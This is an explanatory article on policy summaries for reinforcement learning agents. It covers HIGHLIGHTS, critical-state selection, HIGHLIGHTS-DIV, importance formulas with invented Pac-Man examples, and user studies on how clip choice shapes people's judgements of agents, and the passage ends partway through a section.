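# Policy summaries for users: how much variation to show of an agent's behaviour

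## What a policy summary is and how it can mislead

A policy summary is a small set of short clips that shows a person how an agent behaves. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts, such as a game player, a robot vacuum cleaner or a self-driving car. Many agents learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning, so no programmer wrote the rules they follow. Someone choosing between two such agents, or deciding how much to leave to one, has to judge mainly from behaviour. An agent usually produces far more behaviour than anyone can watch, so a person or an algorithm picks out a few moments. Clips of its best or worst moments make the agent look better or worse than it is, and clips that are all similar leave the viewer guessing how it behaves in other situations.

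Some researchers call a policy summary a strategy summary. The literature on it is small. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers on making reinforcement learning agents understandable and listed 29 on summarising a policy. Of those, 13 summarise it by showing sequences of states and actions.

### The agent and its policy

Several of the experiments use the arcade game Pac-Man, which is also a convenient running example. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses a version in which Pac-Man moves through a maze and earns 10 points for each ordinary food pellet and 50 for each larger power pellet. Ghosts chase it 80% of the time and otherwise wander at random. A ghost that catches Pac-Man eats it, except for a short while after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, when it can eat the ghosts for 200 points each.

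The state is the situation at one step: where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, which pellets remain, and whether the ghosts are edible. The action is a move in one of at most four directions. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, here most naturally the points it has just gained. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. It may always give the same action for the same state, or give a probability for each action.

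In training, the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write this goal as the expected value of Σ γᵗr, the sum of the rewards r over time steps t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of that total if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If Pac-Man is at a junction with a ghost to the left and a power pellet to the right, the Q-value might be 150 for going left and 900 for going right (invented numbers). The wide gap means that a lot depends on this turn. In an empty corridor, the values would be nearly equal. HIGHLIGHTS, the selection algorithm that Amir and Amir named their paper after, picks states with a wide gap.

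Q-values are estimates, and a badly trained agent's estimates can be inaccurate. They also don't show why the agent values an action. Sequeira and Gervasio point out that training passes a reward back to the earlier moves that led to it, so an important move may earn nothing when the agent makes it. When Pac-Man lures three ghosts towards a power pellet, it scores points only at the end, and a viewer who sees just the first half of the manoeuvre may think it reckless.

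### Why anyone has to select

Amir and Amir give two reasons why watching an agent is a poor way to learn what it does. First, much of its behaviour is dull, as when a self-driving car spends an hour in traffic. Second, people who face a long recording give up early or stop paying attention, so they miss the moments that matter. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, add that there are often far too many possible states for anyone to review. Even an experienced driver has never considered many of the situations a self-driving car may meet, such as a tyre exploding on the next car.

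A policy summary can leave out almost all of an agent's recorded behaviour. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2022), Huber, Weitz and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of play from each of three Pac-Man agents. Each summary showed five chosen states, with the ten steps before and after each one, or roughly 1% of the recording.

A policy summary describes an agent's whole policy, whereas an explanation covers a single decision. Amir and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that recommends medical treatment. An explanation gives the reasons why the agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient, after the fact. A policy summary presents a range of patients and the treatment the agent would give each of them, so that a doctor knows beforehand what to expect. A viewer can understand exactly why Pac-Man turned left at one junction without knowing whether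 it usually survives, and can watch clips of what it does without learning its reasons.

In practice, policy summaries and explanations of single decisions overlap more than their definitions suggest. Huber and colleagues note that anyone who studies explanations of single decisions must first choose which decisions to explain, and that this choice may strongly affect what people understand about the agent. Researchers who study these explanations therefore face the same selection problem, though they usually don't call it that.

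### The formal problem

Amir and Amir state the task as follows. From recorded runs of the agent, choose a set of k trajectories,

T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩,

where each trajectory is a run of l consecutive states with the actions taken in them,

⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩.

The budget k reflects the viewer's limited time and attention. The summary consists of trajectories because a single state conveys little. For example, one second of a car driving gives no idea of what the car is doing. In the Pac-Man experiments, k was 5 and the trajectory length l was 40, so a viewer saw 200 steps, which HIGHLIGHTS picked from 50 simulated games.

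This formulation fixes the size of the summary but doesn't specify what makes one choice of clips better than another. Amir and Amir name several possible criteria: how much a different action would have changed the outcome, how diverse the chosen states are, and how often the agent encounters them. With only five clips, showing a rare and dangerous state means leaving out a clip of ordinary play. Amir and colleagues also describe the reverse problem of finding the smallest summary that guarantees, for instance, that it covers the range of possible states. This removes the fixed limit on clips, but the summary may become longer than people are willing to watch.

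In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) say that a written summary should capture recurring patterns, stay concise even when the recordings are long, and reflect the actual distribution of behaviour. They object that clips show only fragments, from which viewers have to reconstruct the agent's intentions and how it fails. That seems right, and it is why the choice of fragments matters so much.

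Amir and colleagues divide the work into representing states so that a person can understand them, choosing what to show, and presenting it. Representation matters because a search-and-rescue robot, for example, works from raw sensor readings, while its operator might want only a map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area. The right presentation depends on the agent. Video suits a robot, but charts or text may suit an agent that gives investment advice. Even well-chosen clips can fail if they are presented badly. Sequeira and Gervasio noticed that viewers sometimes could not tell which moment in a clip mattered, and added fades around each one. Amir and Amir left the running score out of their videos so that people would judge the play itself.

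### Overestimation and underestimation

Let J be the agent's measured performance and Ĵ the performance that a viewer expects after seeing the summary. The viewer's error is Ĵ − J, which is positive when the viewer overestimates the agent and negative when the viewer underestimates it. The sign matters because the consequences differ. Someone who overestimates an agent leaves it alone where it will fail, while someone who underestimates it takes over unnecessarily or never uses it. The average error across a group of viewers can also be zero even when half of them expect far too much and the other half far too little.

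J requires a performance measure, which for a game is usually the mean score over many runs. Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and these scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Other measures can rank agents differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports both score and survival time for three other Pac-Man agents. Its "fear-ghosts" agent survived for about 6,490 steps on average, some nine times as long as either of the others, but scored the fewest points (944, against 1,488 and 2,036). A viewer who watches this agent dodge ghosts for minutes and concludes that it is the best player is correct if the measure is survival time, but has overestimated it if the measure is score.

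Judging how well one agent performs is a different task from ranking several. To rank agents A and B correctly, a viewer needs only that Ĵ(A) − Ĵ(B) has the same sign as J(A) − J(B), so errors of the same size and direction cancel out. If a way of choosing clips makes every agent look 20 points better than it is, a viewer can still use the clips to decide which of two agents to buy, but it would be dangerous to use them to decide whether to let an agent drive.

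People can rank agents wrongly when the clips don't represent each agent equally well. Amir and Amir tested summaries that showed only the beginning of a game, as a viewer with limited time might see it. Participants chose which agent they would like to play on their behalf. These summaries misled them most when they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir suspect this happened because the strongest agent took more risks early on. One participant predicted that its risky turns would soon end its game.

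Clips can also completely hide a difference between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that if two agents act alike in the states that matter most, summaries of those states may look alike even when the agents' overall ability differs greatly. Each summary could accurately show how its agent acts in those states, yet the two would be useless for choosing between the agents.

The Pac-Man studies by Amir and Amir and by Huber and colleagues both measured performance judgements by asking people to choose between agents. These choices are good evidence of how well people rank agents, but little evidence of how well they judge an agent's level of skill, since a participant can pick the better player every time and still be very wrong about how good it is.

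### What varies in a summary

Clips can differ in the situations they show, such as Pac-Man alone in a corridor, cornered, or hunting edible ghosts. They can also differ in how well the agent does, with some ending as Pac-Man eats and others as it dies. The algorithm may also choose clips for different reasons, such as a great deal being at stake, the agent meeting that state very often, or the agent having no settled response to it. Sequeira and Gervasio built their summaries around such reasons, and in an experiment with the game Frogger they found that showing only good or only bad moments gave people wrong expectations.

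A summary can vary a lot in one respect and not at all in another. Amir and Amir mention the videos that sports scouting agencies put together, which are often biased towards successful plays. Such a video may show a player in a dozen matches against a dozen opponents and never show a miss. Five clips of Pac-Man trapped in the same corner, three ending in escape and two in death, vary in outcome but hardly in situation. Calling either summary "diverse" is not very informative unless we also say what varies.

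### A constructed example

The following numbers are invented, and they make the size of the errors easier to see. An agent meets routine situations 90% of the time and succeeds in 99% of them. It meets hard situations 10% of the time and succeeds in 60% of those. Its true success rate is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951, or 95.1%.

Suppose a viewer assumes the clips are typical and estimates the agent's success rate as the share of clips in which it succeeds. The table shows the average estimate for different ways of choosing the clips.

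| Clips in the summary | Inferred success rate | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hard situations only | 60% | −35.1 |
| Successes only | 100% | +4.9 |
| Failures only | 0% | −95.1 |
| Routine situations only | 99% | +3.9 |
| Half routine, half hard | 79.5% | −15.6 |

Here, the clips of successes make the viewer overestimate the agent's success rate by less than five points, averaged over everything the agent does. In hard situations, where a person would most want to know when to step in, the same viewer expects success every time but the agent succeeds 60% of the time, an overestimate of 40 points.

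The half-routine, half-hard summary in the last row is the most varied mixture of the two, but it still produces a sizeable underestimate because the agent does not spend half its time in hard situations. A viewer who sees both kinds of situation learns that both exist, but not how common each one is, unless the proportions in the summary match those in the world or somebody states them. Amir and Amir similarly say in their discussion that a summary should reflect how likely the agent is to meet each state, and convey this to the user, so that people don't give particular events too much or too little weight.

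Random selection gets the proportions right on average, but a small sample can be far off. Five random clips contain no hard situation with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. They contain no failure with probability 0.951⁵, or 78%, and the viewer then infers a perfect record. About 20% of the time they contain exactly one failure, and the viewer infers a success rate of 80%. The viewer cannot infer the true rate of 95.1% from any set of five clips, because the observed rate is always a multiple of 20%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hard situation, the viewer would need 29 random clips.

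When the number of clips is fixed, showing more kinds of situation also has a drawback, because it leaves fewer clips for judging how well the agent copes with each. Suppose the hard situations come in five kinds and the summary gives one clip to each. The viewer learns what all five look like but sees the agent succeed or fail only once in each. A single success is likely whether the agent manages that situation 60% of the time or 95% of the time.

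In this example, a summary that misstates agents' success rates can still rank them correctly. A second agent succeeds in 99% of routine situations and 30% of hard ones, for a true rate of 92.1%. A user who sees only clips of hard situations would estimate 60% for the first agent and 30% for the second, which is far too low for both but puts them in the right order. A third agent succeeds in 90% of routine situations and 80% of hard ones. Its true rate is 89%, the lowest of the three, yet the same user would rank it first. Whether that ranking is a mistake depends on where the user plans to use the agent. It may be right for a rescue robot that will face little except hard situations.

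### What viewers make of what they did not see

All of this assumes that viewers take the clips as typical of the agent's behaviour. Real people may do so only in part, since they could allow for the fact that somebody chose the clips, but the evidence suggests that they do not reliably make this allowance. Participants in Amir and Amir's experiments sometimes justified their choice of agent by one event, such as a clip in which a ghost caught Pac-Man.

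Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. When they compared the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training, they chose correctly more often from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from random ones, but felt no surer of their answers. Amir and Amir guess that people think a short summary is sufficient because they are unaware of what it leaves out. They did not test this explanation, but it would explain why people don't notice when a summary is misleading.

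Something similar happens with promotional videos, where the robot's maker usually picks the clip. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) reports a survey in which people watched videos of robots and judged what the machines could do. For authentic videos, respondents were right 46.1% of the time when choosing between two answers about the environments a robot could handle, and 27.9% of the time when choosing among three answers about its tasks. If each respondent picked one answer, guessing would have done slightly better. Disclosures that explained elements of the demonstration improved accuracy on both questions. When the same people watched more videos without disclosures at the end of the survey, the improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero.

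## Selecting the moments where most is at stake

Viewers tend to treat the clips they see as typical, so the rule for picking clips matters a lot. One rule is to show the moments when the agent's choice most affects its future reward. Amir and Amir, who built HIGHLIGHTS on this rule, give the example of a car. Leaving the motorway is an important decision because missing the exit means a long detour, but a turn in a city is unimportant if taking the next one would get the car there at about the same time. Saulières lists several later methods that extend HIGHLIGHTS, and Admoni and colleagues still used it as the baseline in their user study.

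### How HIGHLIGHTS works

The importance of a state s is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions available in it:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Researchers had already used this measure to decide when a teacher agent should spend its limited advice on a student agent. HIGHLIGHTS uses it to fill a summary while the agent plays simulated games:

1. The agent takes a step, and the algorithm adds the state and action to a rolling record of the last l steps.
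2. The algorithm computes I(s) from the agent's own Q-values.
3. If the summary holds fewer than k clips, s goes in. If the summary is full, s goes in only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, which then drops out. A priority queue, a list that always has its lowest-scoring item ready for removal, makes this quick.
4. A few steps later, the algorithm saves the rolling record as the clip for s, so that the viewer sees what led up to the important state and what followed.
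5. The algorithm considers no new state until a fixed number of steps has passed, which keeps the clips from overlapping.

The Pac-Man experiments used five clips of 40 steps each, and the important states had to be at least 50 steps apart. Each clip ran for ten steps after its important state. That leaves 29 steps before it, so most of a clip shows what led up to that state.

The table shows how the algorithm processes six states, using invented Q-values and a limit of two clips. The states are far enough apart that the gap doesn't matter.

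| State | Situation | Q-values | I(s) | Clips kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Empty corridor | left 610, right 600 | 10 | A |
| B | Junction, ghost to the left, power pellet to the right | left 150, right 900 | 750 | A, B |
| C | Junction with ordinary pellets all round | left 640, right 600, up 580 | 60 | B, C |
| D | Edible ghost just above | up 980, left 700, right 690 | 290 | B, D |
| E | Ghosts closing in, one way out | up 860, left 190, right 160 | 700 | B, E |
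| F | The same junction as B, in a later game | left 140, right 910 | 770 | B, F |

The summary includes state A only because there is room. State E then replaces state D, the only one in which Pac-Man hunts a ghost. The finished summary shows the same junction twice.

The gap between clips can make HIGHLIGHTS discard an important moment. Amir and Amir don't discuss this, but it follows from their published pseudo-code. As a ghost approaches, importance may climb over several steps. HIGHLIGHTS adds the first state that beats the lowest score in the summary, stores that state's score, and then skips the next 49 states. Suppose it adds a state that scores 300 and the peak of 750 comes six steps later. The clip shows the peak but is stored with a score of 300, so a less important moment that scores 400 can replace it. Sorting the states of a complete recording by importance avoids this problem,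 because the peak then comes first in the list. Amir and Amir selected states during play because this takes less time and memory and could be done while the agent is still training. Huber and colleagues later sorted a recording instead.

### The first experiment

Amir and Amir recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After a tutorial and a quiz on the rules of Pac-Man, each person compared the agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, two at a time. They saw each of the three pairs three times, once with HIGHLIGHTS clips, once with clips drawn at random from each agent's play, and once with the first clips from its play. They received a base payment of $1.50 plus ten cents for each correct choice of agent.

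People chose the better agent most often when shown HIGHLIGHTS clips. Their odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 2.38 times as high as with random clips and 12.09 times as high as with first-seen clips. If people had been right 80% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS (an invented figure), these odds ratios would mean they were right about 63% of the time with random clips and 25% with first-seen clips.

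The advantage over first-seen clips held for all three pairs of agents. First-seen clips were uninformative and also misleading, because they made the best agent look reckless. But they all come from the start of play, so a method could beat them by showing later parts of the game. The comparison with random clips is a better test of whether importance helps. That difference was statistically significant for only one pair, the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. Amir and Amir think the two weaker agents were too alike for people to tell apart easily from any summary, while the weakest and the strongest were so different that random clips were enough.

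Participants' confidence only partly matched their accuracy. They were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with first-seen clips in two of the three comparisons, in line with their better results. They were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips for one pair of agents, but less confident for another. For the pair on which HIGHLIGHTS had improved their accuracy over random clips, they were no more confident with it.

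Participants also rated which of two summaries of the same agent was more helpful, on a scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 favoured HIGHLIGHTS. The median was 6 against first-seen clips and 5 against random ones, but the preference was statistically significant only for the strongest agent. That agent could escape ghosts and also eat power pellets, which let it eat the ghosts. The HIGHLIGHTS clips showed this skill, but the first-seen clips did not, and only some of the random summaries did. Amir and Amir suggest that the weaker agents had fewer skills to show. They also suggest that the weaker agents' Q-values were less accurate, so the algorithm picked worse clips.

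This is reasonable but narrow evidence that selecting clips by importance helps people rank agents. All three agents used the same training method and played the same game. Participants could see different random clips, but they apparently all saw the same HIGHLIGHTS summaries, so the result may depend on about fifteen particular clips. A second experiment with 48 new participants again favoured HIGHLIGHTS over random clips, with an odds ratio of 3.06.

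### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used a similar idea for a different decision. Their user has to decide whether to use a robot at all and, if so, when to take over from it. They call a state critical if a few actions are much better than the rest, and they give two ways to find such states. One uses the Q-values:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − meanₐ Q(s, a) > t,

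where the mean is over all available actions and t is a threshold. In words, acting at random in this state would be much worse than acting well.

The other definition needs only the policy. A state is critical if the entropy of the policy's action probabilities is below a threshold. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are, so it is low when the policy nearly always takes the same action. This definition works only if the agent acts randomly where little is at stake. In each state, an ordinary agent may always take the same action, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with a method that rewards randomness as well as success. Even then, they found the Q-value definition more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of its environment to appear random. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands, the policy can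 vary its commands above the cap without changing where the car goes.

The user first looks at what the policy does in its critical states and rejects it if something is plainly wrong, such as a car that doesn't treat a red light as critical. If the user accepts the policy, every state it meets later falls into one of three cases:

| Does the user think the choice of action matters here? | Is the state critical for the policy? | What the user should do |
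|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Leave the policy alone |
| Yes | Yes | Trust it, having seen and approved what it does |
| Yes | No | Take control |

The case in the last row is difficult for the viewer because a summary shows only a sample of the policy's critical states. When a situation is missing, the viewer can't tell from the clips alone whether the policy doesn't treat it as critical or the sample happened to leave it out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the user must already know the task well and generalise correctly from the examples to the policy's other critical states.

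Their first study tested how people react to such errors, using the arcade game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A state is critical when the ball has almost reached the policy's paddle. Each of the 72 participants saw one of six introductions to a policy. Five were sets of critical states that Huang and colleagues had put together by hand. One set was correct, and one left out a critical state in which the paddle had to move up at once. Two included a state that wasn't critical, with one error milder than the other, and the fifth showed the paddle making the wrong move in a critical state. The sixth group read only that the policy won 95% of the time.

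People reacted strongly to the wrong move. Compared with the group that saw the correct set, they trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it, and more often thought it needed their help. Neither the omission nor the falsely critical states significantly worsened these ratings. With about a dozen people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the omission was easy to overlook, since nothing on the screen looked wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple.

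Participants also said whether they would take control in each of six states. They mostly took over in the two states that they had agreed, before seeing the policy, were truly critical. Almost half of those who had seen the policy act correctly in similar states still took over in a critical state, which suggests that they underestimated it. They tended to take over less than people who had read only the 95% figure. People who had seen the wrong move took over more often, even in a state that was only weakly critical. The groups that saw an omission or a falsely critical state also tended slightly to take over more often (p = 0.11).

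In a second study, Huang and colleagues took critical states from two trained driving policies. The better policy crashed about once every 700 steps. The worse one crashed about once every 640 and also failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty participants saw ten critical states from each policy, ten random states, or a minute of continuous driving.

Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. Their trust ratings leaned the same way, but not significantly. They were also less inclined to take control from either policy in critical situations than people who had seen random states or continuous driving. Huang and colleagues count this as a gain in trust. It could equally mean that people were starting to overestimate the worse policy, which failed in two of the seven critical situations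 participants were asked about.

### Similar clips and extreme moments

HIGHLIGHTS scores each state separately, so it can fill the summary with one kind of situation. The gap between clips separates them in time, but their content can still be similar, as the repeated junction in the Pac-Man table shows. Amir and colleagues give the example of a search-and-rescue robot whose summary shows it avoiding one collapse after another. The operator never sees how the robot deals with a fire, poor visibility or victims in several places.

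In the driving study, Huang and colleagues dealt with this by recording 10,000 steps, taking the most critical 10%, sorting these into ten groups of similar states, and showing the most critical state from each group. Amir and Amir's remedy is a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary.

Even ten quite different clips can all show extreme moments. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that importance scores pick out states where the agent could do far worse than its best. They consider this useful when mistakes have serious consequences, but say that it doesn't help people understand how the agent's behaviours fit together. In a complex environment, the chosen moments may be too far apart in time for the viewer to connect. The selection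 can also be narrow. In the Pac-Man examples in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the most important states had Pac-Man right next to the food when the task was to eat, and close to a ghost when the task was to hunt. Such states show the end of a plan but little of how the agent got there, which is presumably why the long lead-up in a HIGHLIGHTS clip is useful.

Importance measures how much is at stake, not how hard the decision is, so clips of important moments don't necessarily make an agent look worse than it is. When Pac-Man has a ghost on one side and a power pellet on the other, the gap in Q-values is wide, but even a mediocre agent will turn the right way. A summary full of such moments would make that agent look excellent. Importance can also fall to nearly zero when the agent is about to fail. If ghosts have trapped Pac-Man and every move leads to its death,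 all the Q-values are about equally low, so HIGHLIGHTS gives that state low priority. The viewer sees the death only if it falls within ten steps of an earlier important state.

But if the high-stakes moments are the hard ones, and the agent often fails in them, the same rule leads viewers to underestimate the agent. Viewers can't tell which way the error goes unless they know how difficult the important states are and how often the agent encounters them.

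### Scores that depend on the available actions

The gap between the best and worst Q-values also depends on which actions the agent has. Amir and Amir warn that their measure may make little sense when there are many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. Huber and colleagues had this problem when they moved from a Pac-Man with at most four moves to the Atari version, which has nine. Some of the nine overlap. For example, "left" and "up-left" often do the same thing, so an agent may learn to use one and ignore the other. Two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. An agent that hardly ever tries an action has little basis for estimating its value, so the worst Q-value may be arbitrarily low and unrelated to the danger.

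Huber and colleagues replaced the worst action with the second-best:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − second-highestₐ Q(s, a).

*I Don't Think So* adopted the same formula for its HIGHLIGHTS baseline. A badly estimated worst action no longer affects the score, but the formula can instead underrate a state where actions overlap. If "left" and "up-left" both save Pac-Man and every other move kills it, the best and second-best values are equal, so the state scores zero. The next table compares the two formulas with Huang and colleagues' best-minus-mean score in three invented states with nine actions each.

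| Situation | Q-values | Best − worst | Best − second-best | Best − mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, one action escapes | 900, and eight of 150 | 750 | 750 | 667 |
| Danger, two equivalent actions escape | two of 900, and seven of 150 | 750 | 0 | 583 |
| Safe corridor, one action hardly ever tried | 610, seven of 600, and −400 | 1,010 | 10 | 120 |

Best minus worst ranks the safe corridor first. Best minus second-best ranks the second dangerous state last, below the corridor. The mean ranks all three sensibly here, although one extreme enough estimate would distort it too. Amir and Amir also mention the variance of the Q-values as a possible measure.

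There may be no formula for importance that suits every agent. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines importance differently for different environments because the possible actions differ. That is sensible, but whoever makes the summary must then also choose a definition, and that choice changes what the viewer sees.

### When the agent misjudges what matters

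All these formulas rely on the agent's own Q-values, so they can miss dangers that the agent doesn't recognise. Suppose a self-driving car has never learned that running a red light is dangerous. Its estimated values for stopping and for driving on will be close, so the state will score low and the clips may contain no red lights. The summary would then omit the situation in which the user most needs to step in. Amir and Amir make a similar point about low-quality agents, which may fail to recognise the states that people would consider important.

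This makes importance least reliable for the agents that most need checking. It also complicates comparisons, because two summaries may differ in which moments the agents rate as important as well as in how well the agents act. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes both objections, noting that Q-values are only approximations and are hard to compare between agents.

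Part of the difficulty is that agents' Q-values can differ in scale. If one agent's Q-values are all ten times as large as another's, HIGHLIGHTS still picks the right states for each, since multiplying every score by ten doesn't change their order. But a fixed threshold, or an average over several agents, would give the first agent's estimates far too much weight. *I Don't Think So* rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest Q-value and dividing by the range. This puts the values on the same scale, but it doesn't correct the estimates of an agent that is wrong about red lights.

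Amir and Amir suggest combining importance scores from several agents, so that one can reveal a danger that another has missed. This should help as long as the agents don't all miss the same dangers. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) treats the policy as a black box, so it doesn't need Q-values. It replaces some of the policy's choices with a default action and ranks decisions by how much they matter to success. In one of its examples, CartPole, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and a simplified policy that used the default action in the less important states still succeeded. This kind of test can reveal that a decision matters even when the agent's estimates don't show it. But the ranking depends on the default action, since a default that happens to suit a state will make the agent's choice there look unimportant.

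### Scoring whole trajectories

A wide gap in Q-values at one step may also turn out not to matter. *I Don't Think So* describes two driving agents that disagree about which side to overtake on, each rating the other's choice as poor. A few seconds later both cars are past the obstacle and in the same position. To avoid showing such cases, its method for comparing agents scores the difference between the states that the two choices lead to after several steps.

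Amir and Amir had already proposed computing importance for an entire trajectory. In December 2025, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, published a way of doing so. They score a trajectory τ by the average

I(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ ΔQ(s) × R(s, a),

where |τ| is the number of steps, ΔQ(s) is the best-minus-worst gap, and R(s, a) is a second factor meant to reflect how firmly the agent is heading for its goal. They tried several versions of R. The one they preferred divides the value of the current state by the value of the goal state and ignores the sign.

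The runs used to test the scores came from throughout training and included both good and bad ones. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a jointed arm up to a target height in as few steps as possible. In LunarLander, it has to land a spacecraft within 1,000 steps. The table gives averages for the five runs ranked highest by each of four scores.

| Score | Acrobot: steps | Acrobot: reward | LunarLander: steps | LunarLander: reward |
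|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value gap only | 70.0 | −69.0 | 1,000 | 116.87 |
| Gap × how decisive the policy is | 73.2 | −72.2 | 871 | 121.27 |
| Gap × how far the chosen action beats the average | 70.0 | −69.0 | 433.2 | 188.12 |
| Gap × closeness to the goal | 68.8 | −67.8 | 319.2 | 207.13 |

The difference in LunarLander is large. The top five runs ranked by the gap alone all lasted until time ran out, whereas those chosen by closeness to the goal ended in quick landings. In Acrobot, the gain is only about one step, and it isn't clear why the score should work there. The agent loses a point at every step, so state values are negative and rise towards zero as the arm nears its target. The ratio should therefore be largest far from the goal.

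Clifford F and colleagues then took the best run under each score, forced a different action at each step in turn, and let the policy continue from there. They measured improvement by run length in Acrobot and by reward in LunarLander. No change improved the run chosen by closeness to the goal, but some improved the run chosen by the Q-value gap alone.

These tests show that the score finds good runs, which suits Clifford F and colleagues' aim of explaining why the agent's best path beats the alternatives. But a policy summary that used the score to choose clips could leave out the agent's failures. The LunarLander runs came from an agent at different stages of training, and someone who saw only the top five would conclude that it lands quickly every time.

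Averaging also changes which moments count. Leaving out the second factor, a 40-step run with one gap of 750 and 39 gaps of 10 has an average of 28.5, so it ranks below a run in which every gap is 60. HIGHLIGHTS would rank the first run higher because it goes by the single highest state. The "gap only" row in the table therefore doesn't test HIGHLIGHTS, even though both use the same formula for a state.

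Clifford F and colleagues did not show the selected runs to viewers, so the effect on people's judgement is unknown. They also found that the method is less useful for fully trained agents, because their runs are nearly identical in quality. For such agents, they suggest looking for the few critical states within a single run, which is close to what HIGHLIGHTS already does.

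## Spreading the selection over different situations

HIGHLIGHTS compares each new state with the least important state in the summary. Its variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares the new state with the summary state it most resembles. If the new state is more important, its clip replaces that state's clip; otherwise the algorithm discards the new state. A moderately important state can therefore stay in the summary as long as nothing similar scores higher. Admoni and colleagues call this variant a standard video-based benchmark for explaining reinforcement learning agents.

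### Comparing a state with its nearest neighbour

In the earlier example with six invented Pac-Man states, HIGHLIGHTS had room for two clips and showed the same junction twice. The table below shows the results of running HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on those states with two different measures of similarity. "Role" runs from −1, when Pac-Man is chasing a ghost, to 1, when ghosts are chasing Pac-Man. "Column" is Pac-Man's distance from the left edge of the maze. Amir and Amir describe the variant without pseudo-code, so the example assumes that the first two states are added to the summary unconditionally, as they are in HIGHLIGHTS.

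| State | Situation | I(s) | Role | Column | Clips kept, comparing roles | Clips kept, comparing columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Empty corridor | 10 | 0 | 2 | A | A |
| B | Junction, ghost on one side | 750 | 0.8 | 10 | A, B | A, B |
| C | Junction, ordinary pellets | 60 | 0.1 | 4 | B, C | B, C |
| D | Edible ghost just above | 290 | −0.9 | 9 | B, D | B, C |
| E | Ghosts closing in, one way out | 700 | 1 | 1 | B, D | B, E |
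| F | Same junction as B, later game | 770 | 0.8 | 10 | D, F | E, F |

When the algorithm compares roles, the summary contains one clip of Pac-Man hunting (D) and one of it in danger (B). The algorithm drops state E, even though it scores more than twice as much as D, because Pac-Man is in danger in both E and B. When the algorithm compares columns, it drops D instead, because Pac-Man is one square away from its position in B. The viewer then sees Pac-Man in danger at both ends of the maze but never sees it hunt.

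So the distance measure largely determines what kind of variation the viewer gets. Amir and Amir assume that a suitable measure exists. For states described by a list of numerical features, they suggest Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. This is easy to compute for their own agents, which used seven high-level features, but the result depends on the units. A feature that runs from 0 to 100 will outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1. Finding a suitable measure is harder for the agents that Huber and colleagues trained, which work from the raw pixels of the screen. Two screens may differ in many pixels only because Pac-Man has eaten more pellets in one of them.

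The order in which states arrive also matters. Suppose F and B come first and fill the summary. The other four states are less important than either, so HIGHLIGHTS-DIV rejects them all, including D, however different it is. The viewer gets the same two clips of the same junction that HIGHLIGHTS chose. This is unlikely, since the first few states of the first game will rarely be the most important in 50 games. But a milder version seems quite possible, because the rule doesn't check whether a replacement makes the whole set more varied. If the summary has clips at 0.1 and 0.8 on the role scale, a very important state at 0.4 replaces the one at 0.1, and the two clips become more alike.

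Huber and colleagues give a slightly different description of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, in which it adds a state only if it is sufficiently different from those already in the summary. Applying this rule to a recording sorted by importance removes the dependence on order. The algorithm would take F, skip B as a duplicate, and move on to E. But someone has to set the minimum difference. If the minimum gap in role is 0.1, E is added and the summary shows two escapes. If it is 0.5, E is too similar to F and D is added instead.

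### The experiment with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV

Amir and Amir included HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in their second experiment, which had 48 participants and used the same agents and tasks as the first. Each participant compared every pair of agents three times, once each with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, plain HIGHLIGHTS and random clips.

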